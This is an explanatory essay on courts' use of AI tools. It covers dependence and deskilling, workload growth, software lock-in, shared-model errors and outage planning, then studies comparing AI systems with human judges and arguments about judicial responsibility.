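A court can use an AI tool every day without depending on it. If Judge Xavier Rodriguez lost the tool that writes his case timelines, his clerks could write each one in less than an hour. His chambers would depend on the tool if nobody there still had the time or skill to write timelines, or if nobody could tell when one was wrong.

### A month without the tool

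One way to test a court's dependence on a tool is to ask whether, if the tool disappeared for a month, the court could still decide its cases and find the errors the tool had been making. Courts have gone longer than that without their systems. After a cyberattack on 12 October 2023, district courts in 104 Kansas counties had no electronic filing or case management until early January, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*. An AI tool can also disappear because its vendor fails or the court suspends it after a serious mistake.

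A court may be able to work without a tool and still not know how often the tool is wrong. Court attorneys who check debt claims with the Default Assistant could go back to reading the files themselves, so the court could still decide the claims. But if nobody had ever compared the tool's recommendations with an independent reading of the same files, the court would not know how many of last year's recommendations were wrong.

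Courts already depend on technology. Few judges today would want to research a point of law from printed volumes, and hardly anyone thinks they should practise it. When a legal database goes down, everyone notices at once, and the cases in it are still correct when it comes back. But an AI tool can give wrong answers while appearing to run normally, and noticing them takes someone who can do the task without it. A court that can't detect its tool's errors is therefore usually in a worse position than one that can't work during an outage.

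### Losing a skill, or never learning it

No published study seems to have tested how judges or clerks perform without AI after years of working with it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

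The AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent looking. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

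*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
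| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish study estimated 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies measured slightly different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect may wear off once people work without the tool for a while.

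The less experienced doctors did clearly better with the AI. But after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found that almost none of that gain remained once the AI was removed, so it had helped the doctors without teaching them much. This evidence is weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, but it bears on the training of law clerks.

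Clerks who rely on AI from the start may never learn to research or draft without it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* lists damage to the training of junior court staff and lawyers as a possible risk of over-reliance, not an established effect. In US federal courts, this damage could happen quickly because clerks typically stay for only a year or two. If a judge's new clerks use AI for all their research, within about two years the judge will be the only person in those chambers who has done their research without it, and some of those clerks will later become judges.

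The obvious countermeasure is regular practice without AI. If clerks write one memo in five unaided, the court loses about a fifth of the time the tool saves on memos. It loses more if new clerks work unaided for their first three months, which is a quarter of a one-year clerkship. How well such practice would work is uncertain. The Polish centres still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the drop in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice would probably help more if someone checked the clerks' work and told them what they had missed.

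### Work that expands to fill the time saved

A court can come to depend on a tool even if its staff lose no skill, because its workload can grow until it is unmanageable without the tool. According to Worledge and colleagues, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. That is up to about 2,000 hours a year. In their experiment, the Default Assistant reduced review time by 25.9%. The same reduction at the court would bring the total down to about 1,480 hours.

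Suppose the court keeps its 2,000 hours and filings rise. This table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Requests per year | Hours needed with the tool | Hours needed without it | Backlog after a month without it | Time to clear the backlog once the tool returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1,480 | 2,000 | None | None needed |
| 36,000 | 1,780 | 2,400 | 500 | About six weeks |
| 40,500 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 875 | Never, at the same staffing |

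At 40,500 requests, a rise of 35%, the saving is gone. The attorneys are as busy as before, but they can no longer review every request without the tool. In general, a tool that saves a share s of the time allows the workload to grow by

s / (1 − s)

before the court runs out of hours. A saving of 25.9% allows growth of 35%, and a saving of 50% allows the workload to double. Better tools therefore make deeper dependence possible.

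The court's attorneys already work about as fast as the law students in the experiment did with the tool, so they might save much less time and reach the limit sooner.

Filings may well rise. Collections cases in Los Angeles have increased since 2022, and Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more of them. Saxena reports that Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told a conference that AI will increase litigation by making legal services cheaper. Klapper has an interest in that forecast because he sells AI to courts, but his reasoning is sound.

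A court can use up the time a tool saves even if filings don't rise. It could cut staff, or it could use the time for stricter review. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a more restrictive reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of out-of-court statements as evidence, even though applying it by hand would take longer. That might be a very good use of the time, but if the tool then failed, the court would have to lower its standard or fall behind.

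To prevent this, a court can protect review time by staffing as if every request still took four minutes. At 40,500 requests, this requires about 700 extra hours a year, or roughly a third of a full-time post. The attorneys could spend those hours opening citations and reviewing some files without the tool, and in an outage they could return to ordinary review. This is politically difficult because whoever paid for the tool probably expected to save those hours. No trial has tested whether protected time improves court decisions.

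A court also needs to know whether its reviewers still catch mistakes when they are busy. It can test this by seeding errors, which means putting known mistakes into the tool's output and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

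Seeding takes some staff time, and a seeded error that nobody removes could end up in a judgment. Using closed cases avoids that risk, but the check works only if reviewers cannot tell them from live ones. The seeds also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because reviewers may catch every invented quotation and still miss a payment on a page that the tool never retrieved.

### Software and contracts that are hard to change

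Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that turning legal rules into software entrenches them in a new way. Courts that follow precedent already change the law slowly, and software adds another obstacle to change. Crootof warns that the law could stagnate and courts could lose legitimacy as a result.

Suppose the Los Angeles judges adopt the stricter reading of the hearsay rules. Without a tool, they can tell their attorneys and apply it the next day. With the Default Assistant, somebody also has to rewrite the instructions for that requirement and test them on cases that lawyers have labelled under the new reading. Until then, the tool will keep recommending "Satisfied" under the old reading. Worledge and colleagues designed the tool so that changing one requirement hardly affects the others. They still call lock-in an open problem, because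 a court's knowledge takes more work and skill to change once it is in software.

Writing the software also involves choosing an interpretation of the law. In an experiment by Shay and colleagues, programmers turned a speed limit into code that issued tickets. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5.

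Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, describes court software as carrying a "pre-packed" interpretation of the law. A judge can choose between interpretations of a statute, but a user of the software can do only what it allows. England's online system for money claims, for example, limits how many characters a claimant can use to describe the case. Contini adds that whoever owns the software can switch functions on or off, and so becomes a co-owner of the court's procedure.

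Crootof and Contini both wrote before ChatGPT came out. Changing a language model's instructions can be as quick as editing a paragraph of English, which weakens the argument about cost. Testing the change is still slow, because small differences in wording can alter a model's answers unexpectedly. Some permanence is also welcome, because a debtor benefits if the same rule applies in every courtroom, and Contini accepts that software can make the law more certain.

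Contracts can tie a court to a supplier in a similar way. According to Wu, Learned Hand told the Washington Post that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its tool. The Los Angeles court's contract is worth about $314,000 and the Riverside County court's is worth $10,000, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a republished CalMatters investigation.

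The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. The plan covers motions to exclude evidence from a criminal trial and requests for relief after a conviction. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the court evaluates the tool every quarter and will not extend it to other cases until it has proved effective in civil ones. Officials did not describe their criteria in detail. In Riverside, Klapper proposed to start with one common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes".

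Neither court depends on Learned Hand yet. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool in Los Angeles, and seven attorneys have access to it in Riverside. But the tool becomes harder to give up with each type of case a court uses it for, because staff build their templates and habits around it. Learned Hand also runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the tool can change when one of those companies retires a model, even if the court and Learned Hand haven't agreed to any change.

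A court can best negotiate exit terms before signing, while it can still turn the contract down. Useful terms would let the court export its data, instructions and usage records in a form that another product can read. They would also require the vendor to give notice before the underlying model changes and to keep the service running for some months after the contract ends. A vendor may charge more for these terms, and a small court may lack the bargaining power to get them.

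No study compares courts that have exit terms with courts that do not. Exit terms are of little use if a court cannot judge the alternatives, so it should also own a set of test cases. It could build the set from past cases. In Michigan's pilot, users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on such cases, according to Learned Hand (2025). The court can then use the set to test a rival product, or the same product after an update. Preparing the set takes lawyers' time, and the court has to replace outdated cases when the law changes.

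### Many courts, one model

Courts increasingly buy from the same few companies. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, LAist reports. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis also have contracts with the federal judiciary. Products with different names can run on the same model, so a court that checks one against another may get the same mistake from both.

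Suppose 100 judges each have to interpret 100 new statutes, and each judge working alone misreads 5% of them. About five judges misread a typical statute, and their decisions conflict with those of the other 95, which gives lawyers a reason to appeal. Now suppose all 100 judges follow one tool that also misreads 5%. The total number of errors is the same, but every judge misreads the same five statutes. No court has reached a different result on those five, so nothing in the decisions reveals the errors.

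A shared error is easier to fix once found, because one appeal ruling or software update can correct it everywhere. A shared tool that misread only 1% of statutes would also produce far fewer errors overall. The risks of courts sharing a tool are therefore mainly a reason to look harder for errors, and much less a reason to give every court a different tool.

The second danger is a loop in which models learn from judgments that models helped to write. Suppose 100 judgments describe ordinary wear to a carpet, 60 using one test and 40 another. A tool that searches them always drafts the more common test. Next year judges write 100 more, half of them with the tool. The common test appears in all 50 of those and in 30 of the 50 that judges write alone. Its overall share rises from 60% to 70%. If judges writing alone keep using it at its existing overall share, it reaches 75% after another year.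 The less common test becomes rarer although no judge has considered and rejected it.

This example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured such a loop in real case law. The loop doesn't require retraining the model, because a retrieval system can find a new judgment as soon as the database includes it. Developers could exclude AI-drafted judgments or give them less weight, but they would have to know which judgments AI had drafted. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, so an AI-drafted ruling that a judge edited slightly could go unlabeled.

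Having people decide a random sample of cases by hand, without seeing the tool's answer, is the best protection against shared error and has the best evidence behind it. Worledge and colleagues did a hand review of this kind on 188 default judgments and found defects that the court had missed. With three reviews per case at about 14 minutes each, the audit took roughly 130 hours. An audit of that size would take about a quarter of the 520 hours that the tool might save the Los Angeles court each year at 30,000 requests.

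A sample of that size can reveal only large problems. It could not reliably distinguish a court with serious defects in 4% of its judgments from one with serious defects in 8%. Several courts that share a tool could pool their samples, which would divide the work and make rarer errors easier to detect. The reviewers would also get practice working without the tool, which keeps their skills up.

### Working through an outage

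The attack in Kansas shows how a shared system can fail in many courts at once. Newsday reported that it did not affect Johnson County, the state's most populous, because the county still had its own system. Johnson County was due to join the shared system the following year.

The other courts went back to paper under temporary rules set out in state supreme court orders. Lawyers could file in person or by fax, mail or courier, and had to pay by cash, cheque or money order, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch announces plan to restore district*. Officials had discussed how to keep operating on a two-week timeline, according to the branch's *Supreme Court issues new order about court operations*, but the outage lasted about twelve weeks.

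Staff then had to enter the paper filings into the restored system. Svoboda reports in *Kansas District Courts Overcome October Cybersecurity Incident* that some courts shortened their clerks' office hours to give staff uninterrupted time for this, and that a team of about a dozen people from clerks' offices helped. The chief justice put the cost of a full recovery at $2.6 million, according to KSHB's *Kansas courts make stride toward full recovery after October cyberattack*.

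These were ordinary filing systems, and staff could replace them with paper because accepting a document at a counter takes little training. Replacing an AI research tool takes people who can do the research. A court's written procedure for an AI outage should therefore specify who will do each task by hand, which cases come first (such as bail hearings and protective orders), and how staff will check any work the tool left half finished.

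The court can rehearse for an outage by switching the tool off for a week each year. In Los Angeles, a week without the tool for default judgments would take about ten extra hours of attorneys' time, assuming 30,000 requests and the time savings from the experiment. At 40,500 requests, the attorneys would end the week about 200 requests behind, and the court would learn this before a real outage.

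## Whether human judges decide better: the argument from quality

Keeping clerks and attorneys able to work without AI costs a court time every year. One reason to pay for it is that people may decide some matters better than machines do. Spelled out, the argument for keeping human judgement central on this ground has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A court should give each kind of question to whoever answers it best.
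2. Human judges answer some kinds of question better than any available machine.
3. A court should therefore leave those questions to human judges.

The conclusion applies only to questions on which premise 2 is true, and only while it stays true. If a machine becomes better than judges at predicting who will miss court, the same argument supports using the machine for that prediction.

Testing premise 2 also requires a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of standard can determine whether human judges or AI systems score better. Some researchers check whether the decision followed the letter of the law, and some whether a released defendant came back to court. Others compare the answer with a real court's, or ask experts to rate it.

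### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The versions differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal, and in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to the defendant and much less to the precedent, although law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

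In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly the same materials and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The size of the human effect is uncertain because the 31 judges were spread over four versions of the materials, about eight per version.

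Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary dispute, a fictitious car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). In that earlier study, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide the case. They had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which determined whether damages were capped. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, here the state where both parties lived.

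| Court sits in | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law that governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

A decision counts as "correct" if it matches the last column. By that measure, GPT-5 was correct every time and the judges were correct 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Posner and Saran adopted the original researchers' definition of an error as a departure from the law. They add that under a flexible standard like South Dakota's, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard allows.

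Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. So would always awarding full damages, because the cap applies in two of the four rows. With 61 judges, the true rate could be between about 40% and 65%.

GPT-5's perfect score comes from four legally different versions of a single dispute. The original experiment had been public since 2021, so the model's training data may have included it. A judge would also normally have a clerk's memo on a technical point like this one. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a clear rule to tidy facts, and that judges working alone under time pressure often do not.

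### Did the judges make mistakes?

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one. If the judges were wrong, the experiments count against premise 2. But experienced judges may soften a rigid rule when it would produce an injustice, in which case the model's accuracy is a defect. Posner and Saran's blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude wrote and they lightly edited, leans towards the second reading, pointing out that the model decided like students, who are not qualified to be judges.

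That resemblance is weak evidence. Students may follow precedent closely because law schools grade them on it, and years on the bench could make judges wiser but also careless about precedent.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate mistakes from deliberate softening:

- A judge who softens a rule on purpose should do it again in a similar case a month later, whereas a slip should not recur reliably.
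- Shown the rule afterwards, a judge who had made a mistake would correct the decision, and one who had meant it would defend it.
- Deliberate departures should cluster in cases where the rule harms someone who does not deserve it.

The car accident results bear on the last of these. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. That looks purposeful, and *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023) found some evidence of a similar bias towards plaintiffs in a large database of real vehicle accident cases. But if the judges in the experiment had been adjusting the rule to the people in front of them, they should have favoured the more sympathetic party, and they did not.

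Judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard also tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule, according to the researchers' own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems. Habit or confusion is a more likely cause than mercy, because the older rule leads to each state's law equally often, as the table shows, and so does not systematically help plaintiffs.

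The war-crimes result is harder to interpret because sympathy did affect the decisions. But even if the judges intended this, a defendant's likeability is a poor reason for leniency when it has nothing to do with the legal question. The unsympathetic defendant would lose an appeal that a more likeable one would win under the same law.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides better evidence that people weigh justice against rules. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short case descriptions and produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed fair in the circumstances, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Models asked to consider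 sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

In a 2026 lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that this is because models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions. If judges sometimes bend a rule for reasons they leave out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions has little chance to learn when they do so.

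Whether this rigidity matters depends on the question. A court wants the same answer every time when it decides whether a claim is four days late. But deciding whether a tenant behaved reasonably requires the kind of balancing that the models did badly in Katz and Zamir's experiments, so premise 2 is most plausible for such questions.

### Bail decisions and inconsistent judges

Bail decisions can be tested without relying on anyone's reading of the law, because we can observe whether a released defendant comes back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm trained on past cases with judges who were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

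Like Angelova and colleagues, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 12 of those 80 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and "jails" the riskiest 10. If 9 of the remaining 80 fail to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison uses only defendants whose behaviour after release is on record. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test different assumptions.

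In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not have both gains in full. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports the 24.7% as a fall in failures to appear, with other offences falling by 11.1%. The simulated gains extended to violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. This matters because judges may care more about violence or racial equality than about missed hearings.

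Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' errors. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to be too hard on low-risk people whose charge was serious. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from all levels of predicted risk, so these judges were not simply setting a lower limit on acceptable risk.

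When Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do, the model's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own did. The model had learned the judges' general policy, including its faults, but applied it the same way each time. Part of the machine's advantage therefore comes from consistency.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved results where judges make such mistakes, but replacing every decision had ambiguous effects that depended on the weight given to each kind of error. These findings support handing over some predictions much more clearly than they support replacing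 the judge.

Judges are inconsistent outside bail too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge even though cases were assigned at random. Judges also use less information than they think. In one experiment on bail, a rule with two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. US federal judges who say they apply up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes appear to use two. This weakens the claim that judges do better because they take everything into account, although it does not prove that the decisions were bad, since simple rules can be accurate.

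The best-known example of inconsistency, a study of Israeli parole boards, is also one of the weakest. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) opens with this study, which found that the boards ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners straight after a food break and almost none just before the next. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that scheduling could produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a board that avoids starting a long case right before a break will grant fewer requests then, even if hunger has no effect on its decisions.

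In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the PSA alone made more errors than the judge on missed hearings and violent arrests. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* reports 357 cases in which the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, and 159 in which the reverse happened. If both kinds of error count equally, the tool's harsher recommendations were better on balance only if more than half of those 357 people would have failed on a signature bond. Only 18% of people in the whole trial missed a hearing, so a tool that recommended cash bail this often was likely to make more errors than the judge.

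This result is consistent with that of Kleinberg and colleagues, because some of the PSA's errors come from its strict cut-off, and their comparison held the release rate fixed. Their algorithm ran only in a simulation, whereas courts use the PSA. A court choosing between a judge and a tool needs to test the specific tool it would use.

### Newer tests of legal reasoning

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In four steps, the court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, and whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The model read the facts, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. It received either minimal instructions,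 an expert's description of the four steps, or the court's own guide to freedom of expression.

Three senior law students rated the assessments in 22 cases. The assessments nearly always included the four steps, even with minimal instructions. The predictions matched the court in 77% to 82% of cases, a difference of one case. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. Assessments that led to a correct prediction were hardly better than those that led to a wrong one.

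*Tergek v Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that such papers could carry hidden messages and that checking large numbers of them would overburden staff, so it found the restriction on them proportionate. The model missed this practical point and gave weight to a lower court's decision, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned.

Raina and colleagues call the model's reasoning "substantively shallow", which is harsher than their own ratings suggest. The students gave the steps average ratings of 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 for comprehensiveness. They used the court's own assessment as the standard, so the ratings could not show the model doing better than the court. The model also lacked some of the information the court had, including the parties' submissions. In *Tergek*, for instance, the court treated the interference as lawful because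 neither side disputed it, but the model did not have that information. The study shows that GPT-5.4 often misses what persuaded these judges, but it cannot show that the judges decided better.

AI can easily outperform humans when quality is measured differently. Stanford University (2026) reports that 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law, and rated AI answers well above those of other professors. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers (Salinas, 2026). However, explaining settled law to a student is much closer to the car accident problem than to *Tergek*, and nobody in the study had to decide a dispute.

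Two studies give reason for caution about using AI models as examiners to settle these questions. In one of them, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The human examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses in the answers, but GPT-4o as examiner largely overlooked them and gave every paper a higher mark than they did.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. On some answers, one examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the models marked in or near the majority's range, and none of the 26 reproduced the minority reading. Agreement among three leading models was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 among the examiners. High agreement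 among models can hide a disagreement about what a rule means. On an appeal court, the judge with the minority reading would write a dissent, which later courts sometimes adopt.

Models also disagree with one another. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five leading systems whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Each system was highly consistent, but a court that chose one over the other would also be choosing a view of how binding a promise is. If courts used different systems, decisions would vary by product, much as critics of human decision-making complain that they now vary by judge.

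Even a single model can be inconsistent. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text changed with the form of the question and matched human judgement only weakly to moderately. Replacing people with models also does not remove human prejudices evenly. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, models showed less of a halo effect than people, meaning that one good quality had less influence on their view of a person's other qualities. But they showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have suffered a wrong.

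Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and even GPT-5.4 now has stronger successors. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident case suggests that models are quickly getting better at applying clear rules. There is much less evidence on whether newer models are better at weighing a rule against the circumstances.

### Is the difference one of kind?

The legal scholar Elisabeth Paar argued in 2026 that better models will not close the gap between AI and human judges. In her view, judging takes social skill to find the facts, legal skill to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. She holds that AI differs from people in kind, not only in degree, in all three, so it is a mistake to wait for it to become "good enough".

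The studies above hardly test Paar's claim about fact-finding, because they gave the models established facts and no model questioned a witness. Paar argues that a machine processing words and facial expressions does not understand the person who produces them. That may be so, but a judge's understanding does not necessarily lead to more accurate findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class a defendant's demeanour as noise that can mislead a judge. A fair test would give judges and a model the same recorded testimony in cases where later evidence had settled who was telling the truth.

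Katz and Zamir give her claim about legal assessment some support. Models that switch between pure law and pure justice seem to be doing something different from people who balance the two. Yet rewording the instructions narrowed the gap somewhat, which would be unexpected if the difference were one of kind. On applying clear rules, GPT-5's results point firmly to a difference of degree, in the machine's favour.

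Justification depends partly on the quality of the written reasons, which can be improved. An expert's instructions raised GPT-5.4's average rating from 3.95 to 4.45. More fundamentally, Paar argues that a judge must understand why the reasons support the result, drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) similarly argues that even if an AI system predicted perfectly how a good judge would rule, its answer would still come from correlations between patterns in legal texts.

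These may be good reasons to want a human judge, but they would hold equally against a machine that never made a mistake. They therefore cannot support premise 2, which is only about who gives the better answer.

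## Responsibility, reasons and acceptance: arguments that do not rest on accuracy

Even if a machine decided every case correctly, there would still be four arguments for keeping human judges: someone has to answer for a decision, courts owe people the real reasons for it, judges must be free of outside control, and the losing side has to be able to accept the result. But human judges take longer, and someone who waits years for a ruling also suffers an injustice.

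### Who answers for the decision

A court can send someone to prison or take away their children. According to the argument from responsibility, whoever uses such power must explain their decisions and face consequences if they abuse it. A machine has no career, money or reputation to lose, so a person has to decide.

Judges themselves face fewer consequences than this suggests. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer going through a divorce in Nevada, sued the family judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and concluded that an AI system, rather than the judge, had reviewed his motions. This is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk or an ordinary text search could make the same mistake.

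US judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips argued that a judge who leaves the whole decision to AI performs no judicial act. The court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. It said that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function", so immunity applied even if his account was true. The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026), which quotes the main passages, notes that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade did.

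One trial court's ruling on such a weak claim does not settle the question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) describes the case as at least Phillips's tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, none of them successful. Still, the result is easy to defend. Immunity lets judges decide without fearing that the loser will sue them, and it would be worth little if a mere allegation of AI use could remove it. Other ways of holding a judge to account remain:

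| Remedy | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Change the result | A party who can afford it and can point to an error |
| Moving the case | Give it to another judge | Signs that the first judge may not be impartial |
| Discipline | Warn, suspend or fine the judge | A complaint and evidence of misconduct |
| Removal from office | End the judge's career | Evidence of serious misconduct |

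Appeals can correct a machine's ruling as well as a judge's, so they give no reason for a person to decide first. Moving a case, as the Fifth Circuit did in Mississippi, protects the parties more than it punishes the judge. The reason for the move may also have little to do with AI. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that Colombia's Supreme Court moved a criminal case after a signed draft verdict appeared in the file too early. Parts of the draft showed signs of generative AI, but the court acted because the draft already stated conclusions about the defendant's guilt. A draft the judge had written without AI would have raised the same doubt. Only discipline and removal from office affect the person who decided, and both require someone to find out what happened.

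A second objection is that an institution can be held responsible for what its machines do. Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own acts, and a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline in 2024. A government could promise to compensate anyone wronged by a court's AI system, which is more than most people get today when a judge makes a mistake.

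However, compensating people for errors does not protect them from unjust laws. A machine that applies every law correctly also applies the cruel ones, and no person has to agree to apply them. A judge can refuse to sign, resign, or write in the judgment that the law should change. Judges can misuse that freedom, for example by refusing to apply a law that an elected parliament had good reason to pass, but removing it also removes a safeguard against cruel laws.

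The argument therefore supports having a person who knows the case and could refuse to sign; a signature alone is not enough. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen) reports on focus groups with 12 UK judges in 2025. One judge said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and so have to check all of it. A judge who signs fifty drafts in an afternoon without reading them is legally responsible for them, but nobody has considered whether to refuse to sign.

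### The reasons a judge gives and the reasons a judge had

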